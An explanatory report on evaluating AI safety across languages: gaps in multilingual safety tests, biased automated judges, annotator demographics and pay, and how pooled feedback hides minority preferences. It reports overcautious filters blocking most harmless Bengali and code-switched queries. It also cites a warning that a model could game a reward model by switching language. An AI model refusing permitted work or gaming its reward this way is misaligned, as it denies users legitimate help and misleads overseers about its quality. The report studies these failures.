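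Eighteen of the 27 safety sets also don't account for dialects or code-switching, and only five systematically measure unnecessary refusals. In one of those five, a filter that treats unusual text as suspicious blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages. A developer who tested the filter only on harmful prompts could have mistaken it for an excellent safeguard.

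The review involved some difficult judgements. When the second author rescored 12 of the test sets, the two authors gave the same score 51% of the time and scores within one point of each other 92% of the time. The broad gaps are therefore more trustworthy than small differences between individual test sets.

Published research has a similar imbalance. Yong and colleagues examined nearly 300 papers from the main language technology conferences between 2020 and 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as many safety papers as English. Half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, so a reader could easily assume their results apply to every language.

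### What developers report and have promised

Many developers publish a system card or technical report describing a new model's abilities and safety tests. In 2025, Yong and colleagues reviewed the reports for 24 leading models. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but only five reports described safety training and red-teaming in more than one language. Other developers may have done such work without reporting it, but buyers can't rely on unpublished results.

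This count predates the current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a buyer should check the newest system card for each. The card should name the languages tested, give separate figures for harmful answers and unnecessary refusals in each one, and state whether speakers of those languages checked the labels. A single "multilingual" average can hide the result for one language, as Vicuna's did for Bengali. General-knowledge scores, such as those Anthropic publishes for Yoruba and Swahili, don't measure safety.

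Leading AI companies signed two voluntary commitments at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). They agreed to publish anonymised information about how people use their systems, and to strengthen testing across underrepresented languages and cultures, especially in the Global South.

In Nolan's account, only the commitment on usage mentions publication. A company could test its model in Hausa, keep the results private and still say it had met its commitment. Higher scores in Hausa wouldn't prove that it had run the tests, because models can improve in a language without extra safety testing. Published results for named languages, from tests after February 2026, would be better evidence if they included enough detail about the prompts and annotators for Hausa speakers to repeat the tests.

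## Checking whether automated judges agree with speakers

A developer who runs 700 safety prompts in 20 languages gets 14,000 answers, and someone has to decide whether each one is acceptable. Speakers of Hausa or Telugu who can do this work are hard to find, so developers often use an automated judge instead. They therefore rely on automated judges most in the languages where they have the fewest people to check the judges' decisions. Judges can be unreliable even in a language with plenty of text. In the ten-language exercise, the judge missed more than half of the unacceptable Japanese answers.

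### How one error spreads

Automated judges are fast and cheap. In the 2023 study that introduced the method, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of published research. The 2023 study tested only English.

If a Hausa speaker wrongly approves an answer, she adds one bad label to a dataset, and other annotators may outvote her. A reward model that makes the same mistake repeats it whenever a similar answer comes up in training, and the language model learns to write more answers of that kind. The developer may then test the new version with an automated judge that also makes this mistake and approves those answers.

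The damage depends on how the developer uses the scores. When a reward model compares two answers, only the difference between their scores matters. If it adds 2 points to everything in Hindi, the difference between two Hindi answers stays the same. But the bonus matters when the developer applies one cut-off to every language, such as one for filtering out unsafe answers. It also matters when the developer compares answers in different languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, warn that a model could then learn to earn more reward just by switching language.

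### Higher scores in lower-resource languages

Zhou and colleagues looked for such a bonus by having models score the same content in 23 languages. They used RewardBench, a set of English requests, each with a better and a worse answer, and M-RewardBench, which extends it to 22 other languages. They say that professional translators produced every version and that people checked the results. The requests cover ordinary chat, deliberately difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

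Researchers normally use these collections to measure pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model scores the better answer higher. Zhou and colleagues examined the scores themselves. They took about 400 of the worse answers in each language and had four judges mark them from 1 to 5. Four reward models also scored these answers, using their own scales.

The four judges gave the Hindi answers an average score of 3.71, the English answers 3.25 and the Italian answers 3.20. The reward models scored Greek highest and English lowest. Their scores tended to be higher for languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl (a rank correlation of −0.81), and this link was weaker for the judges. Some pairs of models had quite different scoring patterns, but most put the same languages near the top and bottom.

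Pairwise accuracy can't reveal this shift, because the scores of the better and worse answers rise together. One reward model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly. With the same cut-off for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For a question about why free speech leads to hate speech, the worse answer treated that premise as true. The model scored this answer −4.51 in English, below the cut-off, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

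For the reward models, the average gap in acceptance between the most and least favoured languages was 33 percentage points, and 43 points on difficult chat. Some of this is due to chance, because each gap is between the highest and lowest of 23 languages, with only about 100 answers per language. The abstract also overstates how well the models ranked pairs, giving pairwise accuracy as above 90% when the averages for the eight models range from 80% to 91%.

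Two newer judges showed the same tendency, though neither is close to today's best models. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scored languages was 0.55 to 0.63 points with GPT-4.1 mini and 0.71 to 1.28 points with Qwen3-32B.

The proposed cause is uncertainty. A model that is poor at recognizing good Hindi may score it less strictly. To test this, the researchers measured how improbable each answer was under the language model that the reward model was built on. Languages with more improbable text did get higher scores (rank correlation 0.81). But language still predicted the score after they controlled for improbability, and within a single language, the more improbable chat answers often scored lower. Uncertainty is therefore at most part of the explanation.

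These results don't show what happens in Hausa, because all 23 languages tested have medium or high resources. The study also had no human scores on the same scale, so it can't show which language's scores were right. Studies that compare automated judges with people differ on which gives higher scores. The review cites a study in which GPT-4 tended to score higher than people when the people disagreed with each other, especially in lower-resource languages and those not written in Latin script. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), however, native speakers of ten African languages mostly gave a language tutor's answers higher scores than GPT-5.2 did. A tester therefore has to measure whether a judge's scores are too high instead of assuming they are.

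### Results that depend on the judge and its instructions

Replacing one automated judge with another can raise marks in one language and lower them in another. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had six models mark the same software projects out of 100, with the judging prompts in eight languages. GPT-4o's marks were 36 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English but 11 points lower in Spanish. For 7 of the 15 pairs of judges, which judge gave higher marks depended on the language.

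This ranking shows which judge is more generous, not which is more accurate. But a developer who chose GPT-5.4 because it marks strictly in English would get the more lenient of the two judges in Spanish.

The language of the instructions can also affect a judge's marks. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested four open judges in 27 languages, mostly African. Translating the instructions into the language of the answer raised Gemma 3's marks by an average of 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Aya's marks fell by 1.56 in Hausa and 2.16 in Yoruba, although most of the texts were reference answers written by people. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, so bad translations may partly explain these drops.

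The order of the answers can also change a verdict. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested one 7-billion-parameter model as a judge, using ten good answers per language, each paired with deliberately damaged copies. Swapping the order within a pair changed the verdict for 52% of the Swahili pairs and 37% of the English ones. Ten answers per language are far too few to compare languages reliably, but a developer can run the same check on any judge without recruiting speakers.

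### How researchers have checked their judges

The review found 33 papers in the main archive of language-technology research that used an automated judge in several languages or in a low-resource language. Of these, 23 compared the judge with people or known correct answers in at least one language. Eight reported no direct check, and two checked only whether the judge was consistent.

Many of the 23 did not check every language they used the judge in. One team built a judge of dialogue quality for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English, where ratings already existed. Three of the eight papers without a check used their judges in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. Fifteen papers relied on a single family of models, and ten of them used only GPT. The search covered only titles and abstracts up to November 2025, so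 it missed some papers from that period and all later ones.

An automated judge can give consistent results and still be wrong. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had a judge mark passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities. In Hausa, the judge's repeated runs matched each other with a score of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The judge scored 0.08 against the passages people marked, or 0.20 with credit for partial overlap. People also disagreed with each other much more than the judge's runs did, so even a good judge could not have scored very high.

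Judges do better on some tasks. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of translations correlated with native speakers' ratings at more than 0.86 in French and Indonesian and at least 0.73 in Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. All five correlations matched or exceeded the agreement that researchers usually report between two people on this task. A judge may therefore be good enough for some work in a language with little data, as long as somebody has tested it in that language.

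### What Cohen's kappa measures

Raw agreement can make a useless judge look good. If speakers consider 90% of answers safe, a judge that calls everything safe will agree with them 90% of the time and catch nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a speaker each call 90 of 100 answers safe, and they agree on 90 answers. By chance, they would both say "safe" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "unsafe" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. It is this low because the judge passes 5 of the 10 answers that the speaker rejects, even though the two agree on 85 safe answers. If each had called half of the answers safe, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

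A common minimum for kappa is 0.60, though many textbooks ask for 0.80, according to *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025). Neither threshold works well when one label is very rare. Anyanwu and colleagues had two people label 120 Yoruba answers from each model as harmful or not. Kappa was 0.98 for Aya's answers and 0.66 for Qwen3's. But Qwen3 gave almost no harmful answers in Yoruba, so a single disagreement could produce the lower figure. If one rater marked two answers as harmful and the other marked only one of those two, kappa would be 0.66 even though they agreed on 119 of 120.

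Kappa also doesn't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. A tester should therefore publish the counts behind it.

### Why pooling languages hides failures

Researchers often combine languages to get a large enough sample. *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (2026) reports that people confirmed a judge's labels in 104 of 117 cases (89%, kappa 0.86) across seven languages, including English, Igbo and Yoruba. If the cases were split evenly, each language would have about 17, and all 13 disagreements could be in Yoruba. Agreement in Yoruba would then be about 24%, while the overall figure would still be 89%. The annotators saw the judge's label before deciding, which probably increased agreement.

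Pooling answers across languages can even produce an acceptable kappa when kappa is 0 in each language. Suppose a judge and a speaker each call 90% of English answers safe and 90% of Hausa answers unsafe, but within each language they agree no more often than chance. Agreement is then 82% in both languages, and kappa is 0. When the tester combines equal numbers of answers from each language, agreement is still 82%, but each rater now calls half of the answers safe, so chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.64. The judge would pass the usual threshold only because both raters call Hausa answers unsafe more often than English ones.

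Reporting agreement separately for a few languages helps only if they include the difficult ones. For the South Asian safety test, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report kappas of 0.69 for Hindi, 0.67 for Bengali and 0.65 for Marathi. They give none for Odia, Kannada or Punjabi, the languages in which their judge most often labelled answers as ambiguous or as refusals.

Combining different types of answers causes the same problem. In *KoAGE* (2026), a test of new Korean words, the judge agreed with a Korean expert on 81% of 150 answers. Agreement was 91% when the model only had to define the word, and 72% when it had to define the word as used in a given context.

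### Validating a judge for one language

A developer should repeat this procedure for every language, English included:

1. Draw about 400 answers at random from the system under test. If the judge and speakers agree on about 90% of them, the sample measures agreement to within 3 percentage points.
2. Add answers to difficult prompts until speakers have rejected about 100 in total. This measures the share of unacceptable answers that the judge misses to within about 10 points. Report these answers separately from the random sample, because kappa depends on how common unacceptable answers are.
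3. Have at least two native speakers label every answer independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the model. At two minutes an answer, the random sample takes two people about 27 hours in total.
4. Compare the speakers with each other first. If their kappa is below about 0.6 and unacceptable answers are not very rare, rewrite the guidelines and try again. A judge can't reliably match people who don't agree among themselves.
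5. Have a third speaker settle the disagreements, and keep a list of those answers as borderline cases.
6. Compare the judge with the settled labels. Report raw agreement, kappa, the share of unacceptable answers it passed and the share of acceptable answers it rejected.
7. Repeat the check whenever the judge, its instructions or the kind of answer changes.

Speakers should still decide some cases even when a judge passes. The developer should send them any answer that scores close to the cut-off, resembles the borderline cases, or gets a different verdict when the order or wording changes. Speakers should also see a random sample of the rest, because a judge can be consistently wrong about a word it doesn't recognise, such as the Hausa name of a rat poison.

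### How much the proposed repairs help

Researchers have tried to correct automated judges in several ways. Zhou and colleagues subtracted each language's average bonus from its scores. Mahmood and colleagues adjusted each judge's scores in each language so that the judges kept the same order in every language. Mehrabi and colleagues had judges translate answers into English before marking them. In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) had a judge translate each case into several languages and give a verdict in each. If the verdicts conflicted, the judge was shown them with its reasons and tried again, for up to three rounds.

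| Repair | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for each language, Zhou and colleagues | Gap in acceptance between languages | 33.4 → 11.6 points |
| Correction for each judge and language, Mahmood and colleagues | Agreement with human preferences | 68.7% → 76.6% |
| Translation into English first, Mehrabi and colleagues | Average correlation with human ratings, African languages | 0.37 → 0.27 |
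| Reconsidering conflicting verdicts, Fu and Lu | Accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter judge on six tests | Up 1.4 to 6.0 points |
| Reconsidering conflicting verdicts, Fu and Lu | Accuracy of Claude 4.5 Sonnet on two tests | Up 2.7 and 3.1 points |

The correction for each language is simple and removes most of the gap. Zhou and colleagues measured the improvement on the same answers they had used to calculate the correction, so it would probably be smaller on new ones. Calculating the correction also requires answers with the same content in every language. If an office instead used its chatbot's ordinary answers, and the Hausa ones really were worse, the correction would raise their scores and hide the problem.

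Code-switching causes further errors because the software must identify the language before it can apply the right correction. When the researchers put Hindi content inside English sentences, a language detector labelled 44% of the mixed prompts as English. The cut-off meant for English then let through 75% of the answers, instead of the intended 50%.

The correction by Mahmood and colleagues needs no human labels, but it can't detect an error that all the judges share. Suppose one judge gives English answers an average of 80 and Hausa answers 60, while a second gives both 60. After the correction, the averages are 75 and 65 for the first judge and 65 and 55 for the second. The first now scores 10 points higher than the second in both languages, but the average of the two judges is still 70 in English and 60 in Hausa. If both judges originally scored Hausa answers too low, the Hausa average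 is still too low.

This makes the gain in the table puzzling, because it came from averaging five judges' verdicts, and the correction shouldn't change that average. The researchers counted ties as errors, so tiny rounding differences might have broken some ties.

All four judges did worse when the answers were first translated into English than when they marked the original text with English instructions. But the answers were already translations, and translating them again can hide awkward Yoruba that a speaker would notice. Translating first may work better for deciding whether advice is dangerous. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that judging in English gave similar scores to judging the original for well-resourced languages but shifted the scores for Zulu. It compared two sets of automated scores, so it doesn't show which set was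 right.

Fu and Lu provide the clearest evidence of better judgement, because their tests had known correct answers. Simply taking a majority vote across languages was much worse on some tests, and on one commonsense test it cut accuracy from 67% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Reconsidering requires many more calls to the model. The tests also covered questions with one right answer, so the gains may not carry over to safety or tone.

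Developers can also train a model to respond consistently across languages. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, did this successfully in 26 languages, but for models that answer questions rather than judges. A judge trained this way might make the same mistake in every language. Its errors would also be harder to notice, because its verdicts would differ less often between Hausa and English, and such a difference is a useful sign that a Hausa speaker should look at the answer.

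## Checking who supplies the human feedback

If the speakers who checked an automated judge were all young graduates from one city, the judge can agree with them and still be wrong for most speakers of the language. A reward model has the same weakness if its annotators were all alike. The tailor in Kano will probably never compare two answers for an AI company, so her needs will influence training only if people who speak and live somewhat like her have done that work.

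### What to ask about an annotator pool

A developer who says that its annotators come from 40 countries has revealed very little about their languages. It should answer these questions separately for each language:

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Where do the annotators live, and where did they grow up? | A Hausa speaker in London may not know how taxes work in Kano |
| In which languages did they rate answers? | Someone who speaks Hausa may have rated only English |
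| Which dialects do they speak? | They may all prefer the standard variety |
| Who checked their fluency, and how? | People may overstate it to get work |
| What language were the instructions in? | English instructions exclude people who can't read English |
| What did they earn per hour, counting unpaid training? | Poor pay encourages people to rush |
| How many people judged each item? | One judgement can't reveal a disagreement |
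| How did the developer settle disagreements? | A majority vote hides the minority's view |

How well feedback captures disagreement among speakers depends heavily on the number of annotators per item. Suppose 70% of Hausa speakers prefer one answer and 30% prefer another. A single annotator can't reveal that split. Three annotators will disagree 63% of the time (1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³), and ten will disagree 97% of the time. But even ten can't measure the split precisely. If six of the ten prefer the first answer, the true share could plausibly be from about 31% to 83%.

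A developer who takes a majority vote records the same result for six against four as for ten against none. It is better to keep every judgement, with an anonymous code for the person who made it, so that other researchers can combine the judgements differently later.

### Why country is a poor stand-in for language

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, but 99% of its text is in English. The researchers wrote the instructions in English and accepted only fluent English speakers. The dataset is useful for studying how people from different places judge English answers, but it contains almost no evidence about answers in the other languages they speak.

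The same problem can arise in a multilingual project. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a large set of preference comparisons that Meta first released in July 2025. Annotators in India worked in Hindi or English, whichever they knew better. A Tamil speaker could therefore count as an Indian annotator without rating any answers in Tamil.

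Country is also a weak guide to what people want from a chatbot. In a survey for the same project, preferences varied widely within each of five countries. The two scales of values the researchers used explained little of the variation between countries.

A worker's recorded country may be false. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts on platforms that hire people to train AI. Pay depends on the worker's recorded country, so someone in a poorer country can earn more by working under a European's name.

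### Why bilingual annotators may differ from other speakers

PRISM and Community Alignment both required participants to know some English. Community Alignment did so because the staff who checked the annotators' work needed to read their explanations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not represent places where nobody speaks English. They also suspect the requirement made it harder to recruit people with less education, and education was the characteristic they found hardest to balance.

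Bilingual annotators may also judge the language itself differently. Someone who knows English can often understand a clumsy Hausa answer by recognising the English phrase behind it, while a Hausa speaker who doesn't know English might find the same answer baffling.

A developer can test whether annotators who read English prefer different Hausa answers from annotators who don't. Both groups can compare about 100 pairs of answers, in which one answer follows English wording closely and the other uses everyday Hausa. Both should get their instructions in Hausa. If the English readers choose the everyday answer 50% of the time and the other group chooses it 60% of the time, the developer needs about 390 judgements from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each person judges many pairs.

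### Comparing four open datasets

Two other well-known datasets relied on volunteers. In *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023), volunteers wrote both sides of conversations with an imaginary assistant and ranked the replies. In *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024), volunteers wrote and edited requests and answers for a model to imitate. Aya contains no preference comparisons, but its contributors still shaped what models learned to say.

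| | PRISM | OpenAssistant | Aya | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | Over 13,500 | 2,997 registered | 3,603 |
| Where they live | 38 countries | Worldwide | 119 countries | 5 countries |
| Languages | 99% English | 35, mostly English and Spanish | 65 | 5, with 66% of comparisons not in English |
| Fluency and instructions | Fluent English required, instructions in English | Open to volunteers, who could flag messages in the wrong language | Volunteers chose languages they knew well | Native speakers outside India, some English required, instructions in English |
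| Pay per hour | £9 | None | None | $28 to $90 |
| People per item | One per prompt | Several per ranking | Usually one writer, with review by others | At least ten on 2,582 prompts |
| Disagreements | Individual ratings kept | Rankings merged into one | Later volunteers edited and rated the work | Individual choices kept |

The table doesn't include dialects, about which these projects collected little information. Aya's registration form asked about them, but only 6.6% of users named one. Kirk and colleagues have no information on which varieties of English their participants spoke.

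The languages in OpenAssistant depended largely on who heard about the project. Köpf and colleagues attribute the large amount of Spanish to publicity from prominent figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning. But *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, ranks German second, with 20% of the contributions to Spanish's 10%. The data are public, so a tester can count the contributions in each language. Among the 270 volunteers who answered a survey, 89.1% were male and the median age was 26.

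Köpf and colleagues merged conflicting rankings using a variant of Tideman's method, a voting system. The standard version counts how many annotators prefer each answer to each of the others. It then accepts majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. The resulting ranking is consistent, but it doesn't show how close the votes were or whether the losing side all spoke the same dialect.

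### What volunteers supplied in African and Indian languages

Aya is the only one of the four with a lot of material in African languages. About 27% of its contributions came from the African region and 59% from Asia. Malagasy had the most examples (14,597) and Kurdish had the fewest (79). Tamil, Nepali and Hindi were among the languages whose volunteers shared the work most evenly.

In many other languages, a few people supplied nearly all the examples. The median language had 15 annotators. Twelve languages had at most five contributors, and Zulu and Sindhi had only one each. If a sole contributor misunderstands the task, the language may have no good examples at all. One volunteer made such a mistake, submitting 3,684 entries in English, Somali and Standard Arabic without phrasing them as requests and answers. Singh and colleagues had volunteers review each other's work, which offers little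 protection in a language with only one or two active volunteers.

The reviews may also have been biased towards length. Volunteers tended to approve longer examples (a correlation of 0.27), perhaps because the guidelines encouraged them to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Someone who reads slowly or pays for data might have preferred the shorter ones.

Small technical choices affected who could take part. At first, volunteers could sign in only through Discord, a chat service that few people use in some countries, so the organisers added Google accounts. Nearly half of users worked on a phone. The average annotator contributed on only five days, so a project like this has to keep recruiting. Paying native speakers under contract, as AfriGuard does, could make such a project less dependent on volunteers.

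### How similar answers hide people's preferences

Even a well-chosen annotator can't express a preference if all the answers are much the same. Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens, starting with a survey of 15,000 people. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's population on age, gender, education and region.

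Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or writing help, and chose the best of four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the answers to express different values, and the fourth was the usual answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. Most sets of answers used one of two scales from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual self-expression.

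The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o place the answers on the two scales. GPT-4o was right 80% to 91% of the time on answers whose values were already known. In English, all the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values and matched only 41% of people's preferences. The tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers moved towards traditional and survival values. A tester who measures a model's values only in English may therefore misjudge the values in the answers Hindi speakers get.

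To create answers for annotators to compare, developers usually run a model several times with some randomness. On average, a set of four such answers included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time and one expressing survival values 30% of the time.

A reward model learns only from differences between scores. Suppose an answer's score includes the amount of religious content multiplied by a weight, w, for how much annotators value such content. If two answers have the same amount, that term cancels out of the difference, so w can't be estimated from choices between them, however many annotators are recruited.

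Zhang and colleagues found that it helped simply to ask one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer to 53%.

They also tested whether a model could learn a particular value from each kind of set. An automated judge picked the answers that best expressed the value, and they trained two Llama models on its choices. With ordinary sets, the trained models mostly beat the originals only slightly more than half the time. With varied sets, the paper reports win rates of around 70% to 90%, which overstates the result for secular values, where the rates were 55% to 70%. The same judge picked the training answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that varied sets make values easier to learn, but not that people liked the trained models better.

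For the Community Alignment dataset, annotators made 233,319 comparisons between varied answers in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and explained their choices in 44% of cases. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt.

The dataset is the best of the four for studying disagreement, but it would need changes before being copied in Hausa. Its five languages all have far more digital text than Hausa does. Llama generated the 1,146 preset prompts in English, and professionals translated them. Annotators also wrote their own prompts, but Llama generated all the answers. If a model writes poor Hausa, all four answers may be bad, and the annotator's choice will show only which is the least bad. In a small pilot before the survey, participants who disliked every answer could describe the one they wanted.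 A Hausa project should offer that option throughout.

### What laboratories disclose about their annotators

DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) is one of the more open early examples. It gives the annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, income and education, and states that all of them lived in the United Kingdom and had English as their first language. Readers can at least see that this pool couldn't have represented Hausa speakers.

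Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't appear to publish how many people supply preference comparisons in each language for their current models, who those people are or how often they disagree. A buyer therefore can't tell whether anyone compared two Hausa answers to help train a model.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, but it didn't check whether they disclose which languages their annotators speak. It did check whether they disclose the languages of the training text, and how they pay the people who create data for their largest sources, where those people are and what protections they have. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the questions changed between the two editions, so the fall may partly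 reflect a harder test.

The 2026 review points out that when developers replace annotators with an automated judge, the judge and whoever writes its instructions make decisions that the people who contribute data would otherwise make. Developers who do this should publish the instructions and say who wrote them.

### Asking the public how models should behave

Developers have also asked people outside the company what a model should do. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic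 content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Participants could explain their choices in their own language but had to be able to read English. OpenAI acknowledges that this requirement biased the sample.

The sample was also too small to compare countries well. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which leaves an average of about 37 for each of the other 18 countries. Even with a random sample of 37 people, an estimate of a country's opinion can easily be off by 16 percentage points.

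OpenAI adopted some of the changes that its researchers proposed based on the results, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. The adopted changes were to the Model Spec, and they don't show that a model behaved differently afterwards.

Anthropic's earlier exercise did lead to a trained model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how researchers gathered public preferences on Polis, an online discussion platform. They turned these into a "constitution", a written list of principles, and fine-tuned a model to follow it. The participants were about 1,000 American adults, so the exercise can't show whether the method works across languages.

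OpenAI also paid outside teams to try different ways of consulting the public. According to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*, most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor access to technology, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. A team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, also found that AI tools worked better in some languages than in others. Better recruitment alone would not have solved that problem, because people can't contribute fully through a tool that works poorly in their language.

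### Pay and available work by language

Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI, recruits people to write and judge training material. Its advertisements are among the few public sources on pay by language. *Fluent in Malay?* offers up to $11 an hour in Malaysia, while *Fluent in Dutch?* and *Fluent in Finnish?* offer up to $30 an hour in the Netherlands and Finland.

These rates could reflect the country, the language or both. Comparing rates within richer English-speaking countries partly separates the two. *Fluent in Mandarin Chinese?* offers at most $20 in the United States, Canada and Britain, which is less than the $25 average Outlier gives for English in the United States, although the tasks may differ.

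Advertised rates also change and may depend on expertise. The news agency AFP reported that Outlier listed work in Malay among jobs paying $30 to $50 an hour, about three to five times the maximum in the Malaysian advertisement. The higher rate may have applied to a different country, project or date.

Actual hourly pay can be much lower, because training and meetings are mostly unpaid. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a language worker in Portugal estimated their real rate at about $4 an hour, one in the United States at under $5, and one in Germany at $7. These are a few individuals' estimates, not averages, but they are a good reason to ask developers for total pay divided by total hours, including unpaid ones. For example, someone who earns $11 an hour for ten hours and also spends five unpaid hours in training earns $7.33 an hour overall.

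An advertisement doesn't show how much work is available. Outlier says most people work 5 to 10 hours a week, but it doesn't appear to publish how many tasks it has in each language. AI companies could publish the total hours of human rating they pay for in each language, which wouldn't identify anyone. If a company's figure for Hausa were zero, a tax office in Kano would know to test the company's model with its own Hausa speakers before using it.

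## Whose values the model learns when feedback is unequal

A developer that pays for some Hausa feedback usually still pools it with everyone else's and trains one reward model on all of it. Pooling does no harm on many questions, because nearly everyone prefers a correct, clear answer, but it matters when people want different things. Suppose the tailor in Kano asks a chatbot whether to hire her nephew or a more skilled stranger. Answer X recommends the stranger, and answer Y recommends the nephew because relatives should help each other.

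### How pooling hides a small group

In an invented example, 95% of the comparisons come from a large group that prefers X 80% of the time, and 5% come from a small group that prefers X only 10% of the time. The pooled preference for X is:

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 76.5%

The reward model fits this with a score gap of ln(0.765 / 0.235) = 1.18, the logarithm of the odds. Without the small group, the gap would be 1.39. People in that group choose Y nine times out of ten, but they reduce X's lead only slightly, so X still gets the higher score when one of them asks the question.

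| Small group's share of comparisons | Pooled preference for X | X's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 5% | 76.5% | 1.18 |
| 20% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 43% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 |

The small group would have to supply more than about 43% of the comparisons to reverse the result.

This calculation assumes that every comparison counts equally, that there are enough of them for chance not to matter, and that the reward model can't tell the groups apart. The last assumption may not hold if the small group compares answers in Hausa and the large group in English, because a reward model with enough Hausa comparisons could learn to prefer Y for Hausa requests only. It can't do this if both groups rate answers in English, as nearly everyone in the PRISM dataset did.

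The developer may not know that the small group exists. A pooled preference of 76.5% looks the same whether two groups disagree or everyone prefers X 76.5% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that anonymous choices between two answers can't reveal hidden groups of annotators, and that finding them requires rankings of at least three answers. A routine accuracy check won't reveal the group either. A reward model that always prefers X gets a respectable score because it agrees with 76.5% of all the comparisons, but it agrees with only 10% of the small group's.

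Training can then exaggerate the majority's preference. In the standard method, a penalty of strength β keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. If training fully succeeds, it multiplies the odds of writing X instead of Y by e^(gap/β). A model that originally wrote X and Y equally often would then write X 76.5% of the time if β is 1, 91% of the time if β is 0.5, and almost always if β is 0.1. With a β of 0.1, the fifth of the large group's choices that favoured Y have no visible effect either.

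A compromise can win when there are more than two answers. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), an idealised reward model behaves much like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average success against the others. If 60% of annotators rank A above B above C, and 40% rank B above C above A, then A beats each rival 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, an average of 70%, so B wins although most annotators prefer A. The rule can protect a large minority in this way, but it does little for a small one. If the second group were only 5% of annotators, A would win with an average of 95% to B's 52.5%.

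Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this doesn't solve the problem, because the method still provides no theory of whose preferences should count.

### PLURAL: preferences generated from a values survey

Recruiting annotators in dozens of countries is slow and expensive. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by generating comparisons from the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries, totalling 156,658 people. They kept 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do, such as whether to put family before leisure. They chose 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the population's mix of sex, age and education.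 Language models then turned each person's answers into everyday requests, each with one response that fitted the person's views and one that didn't.

PLURAL contains about 500,000 comparisons and gives its 20 countries equal weight. By contrast, PRISM drew over 40% of its participants from the United States and Britain, and Community Alignment covers only five countries. But people made the choices in those two datasets, while language models inferred the choices in PLURAL. All of PLURAL's requests and responses are also in English, so the dataset can't show what speakers of other languages think of answers in those languages.

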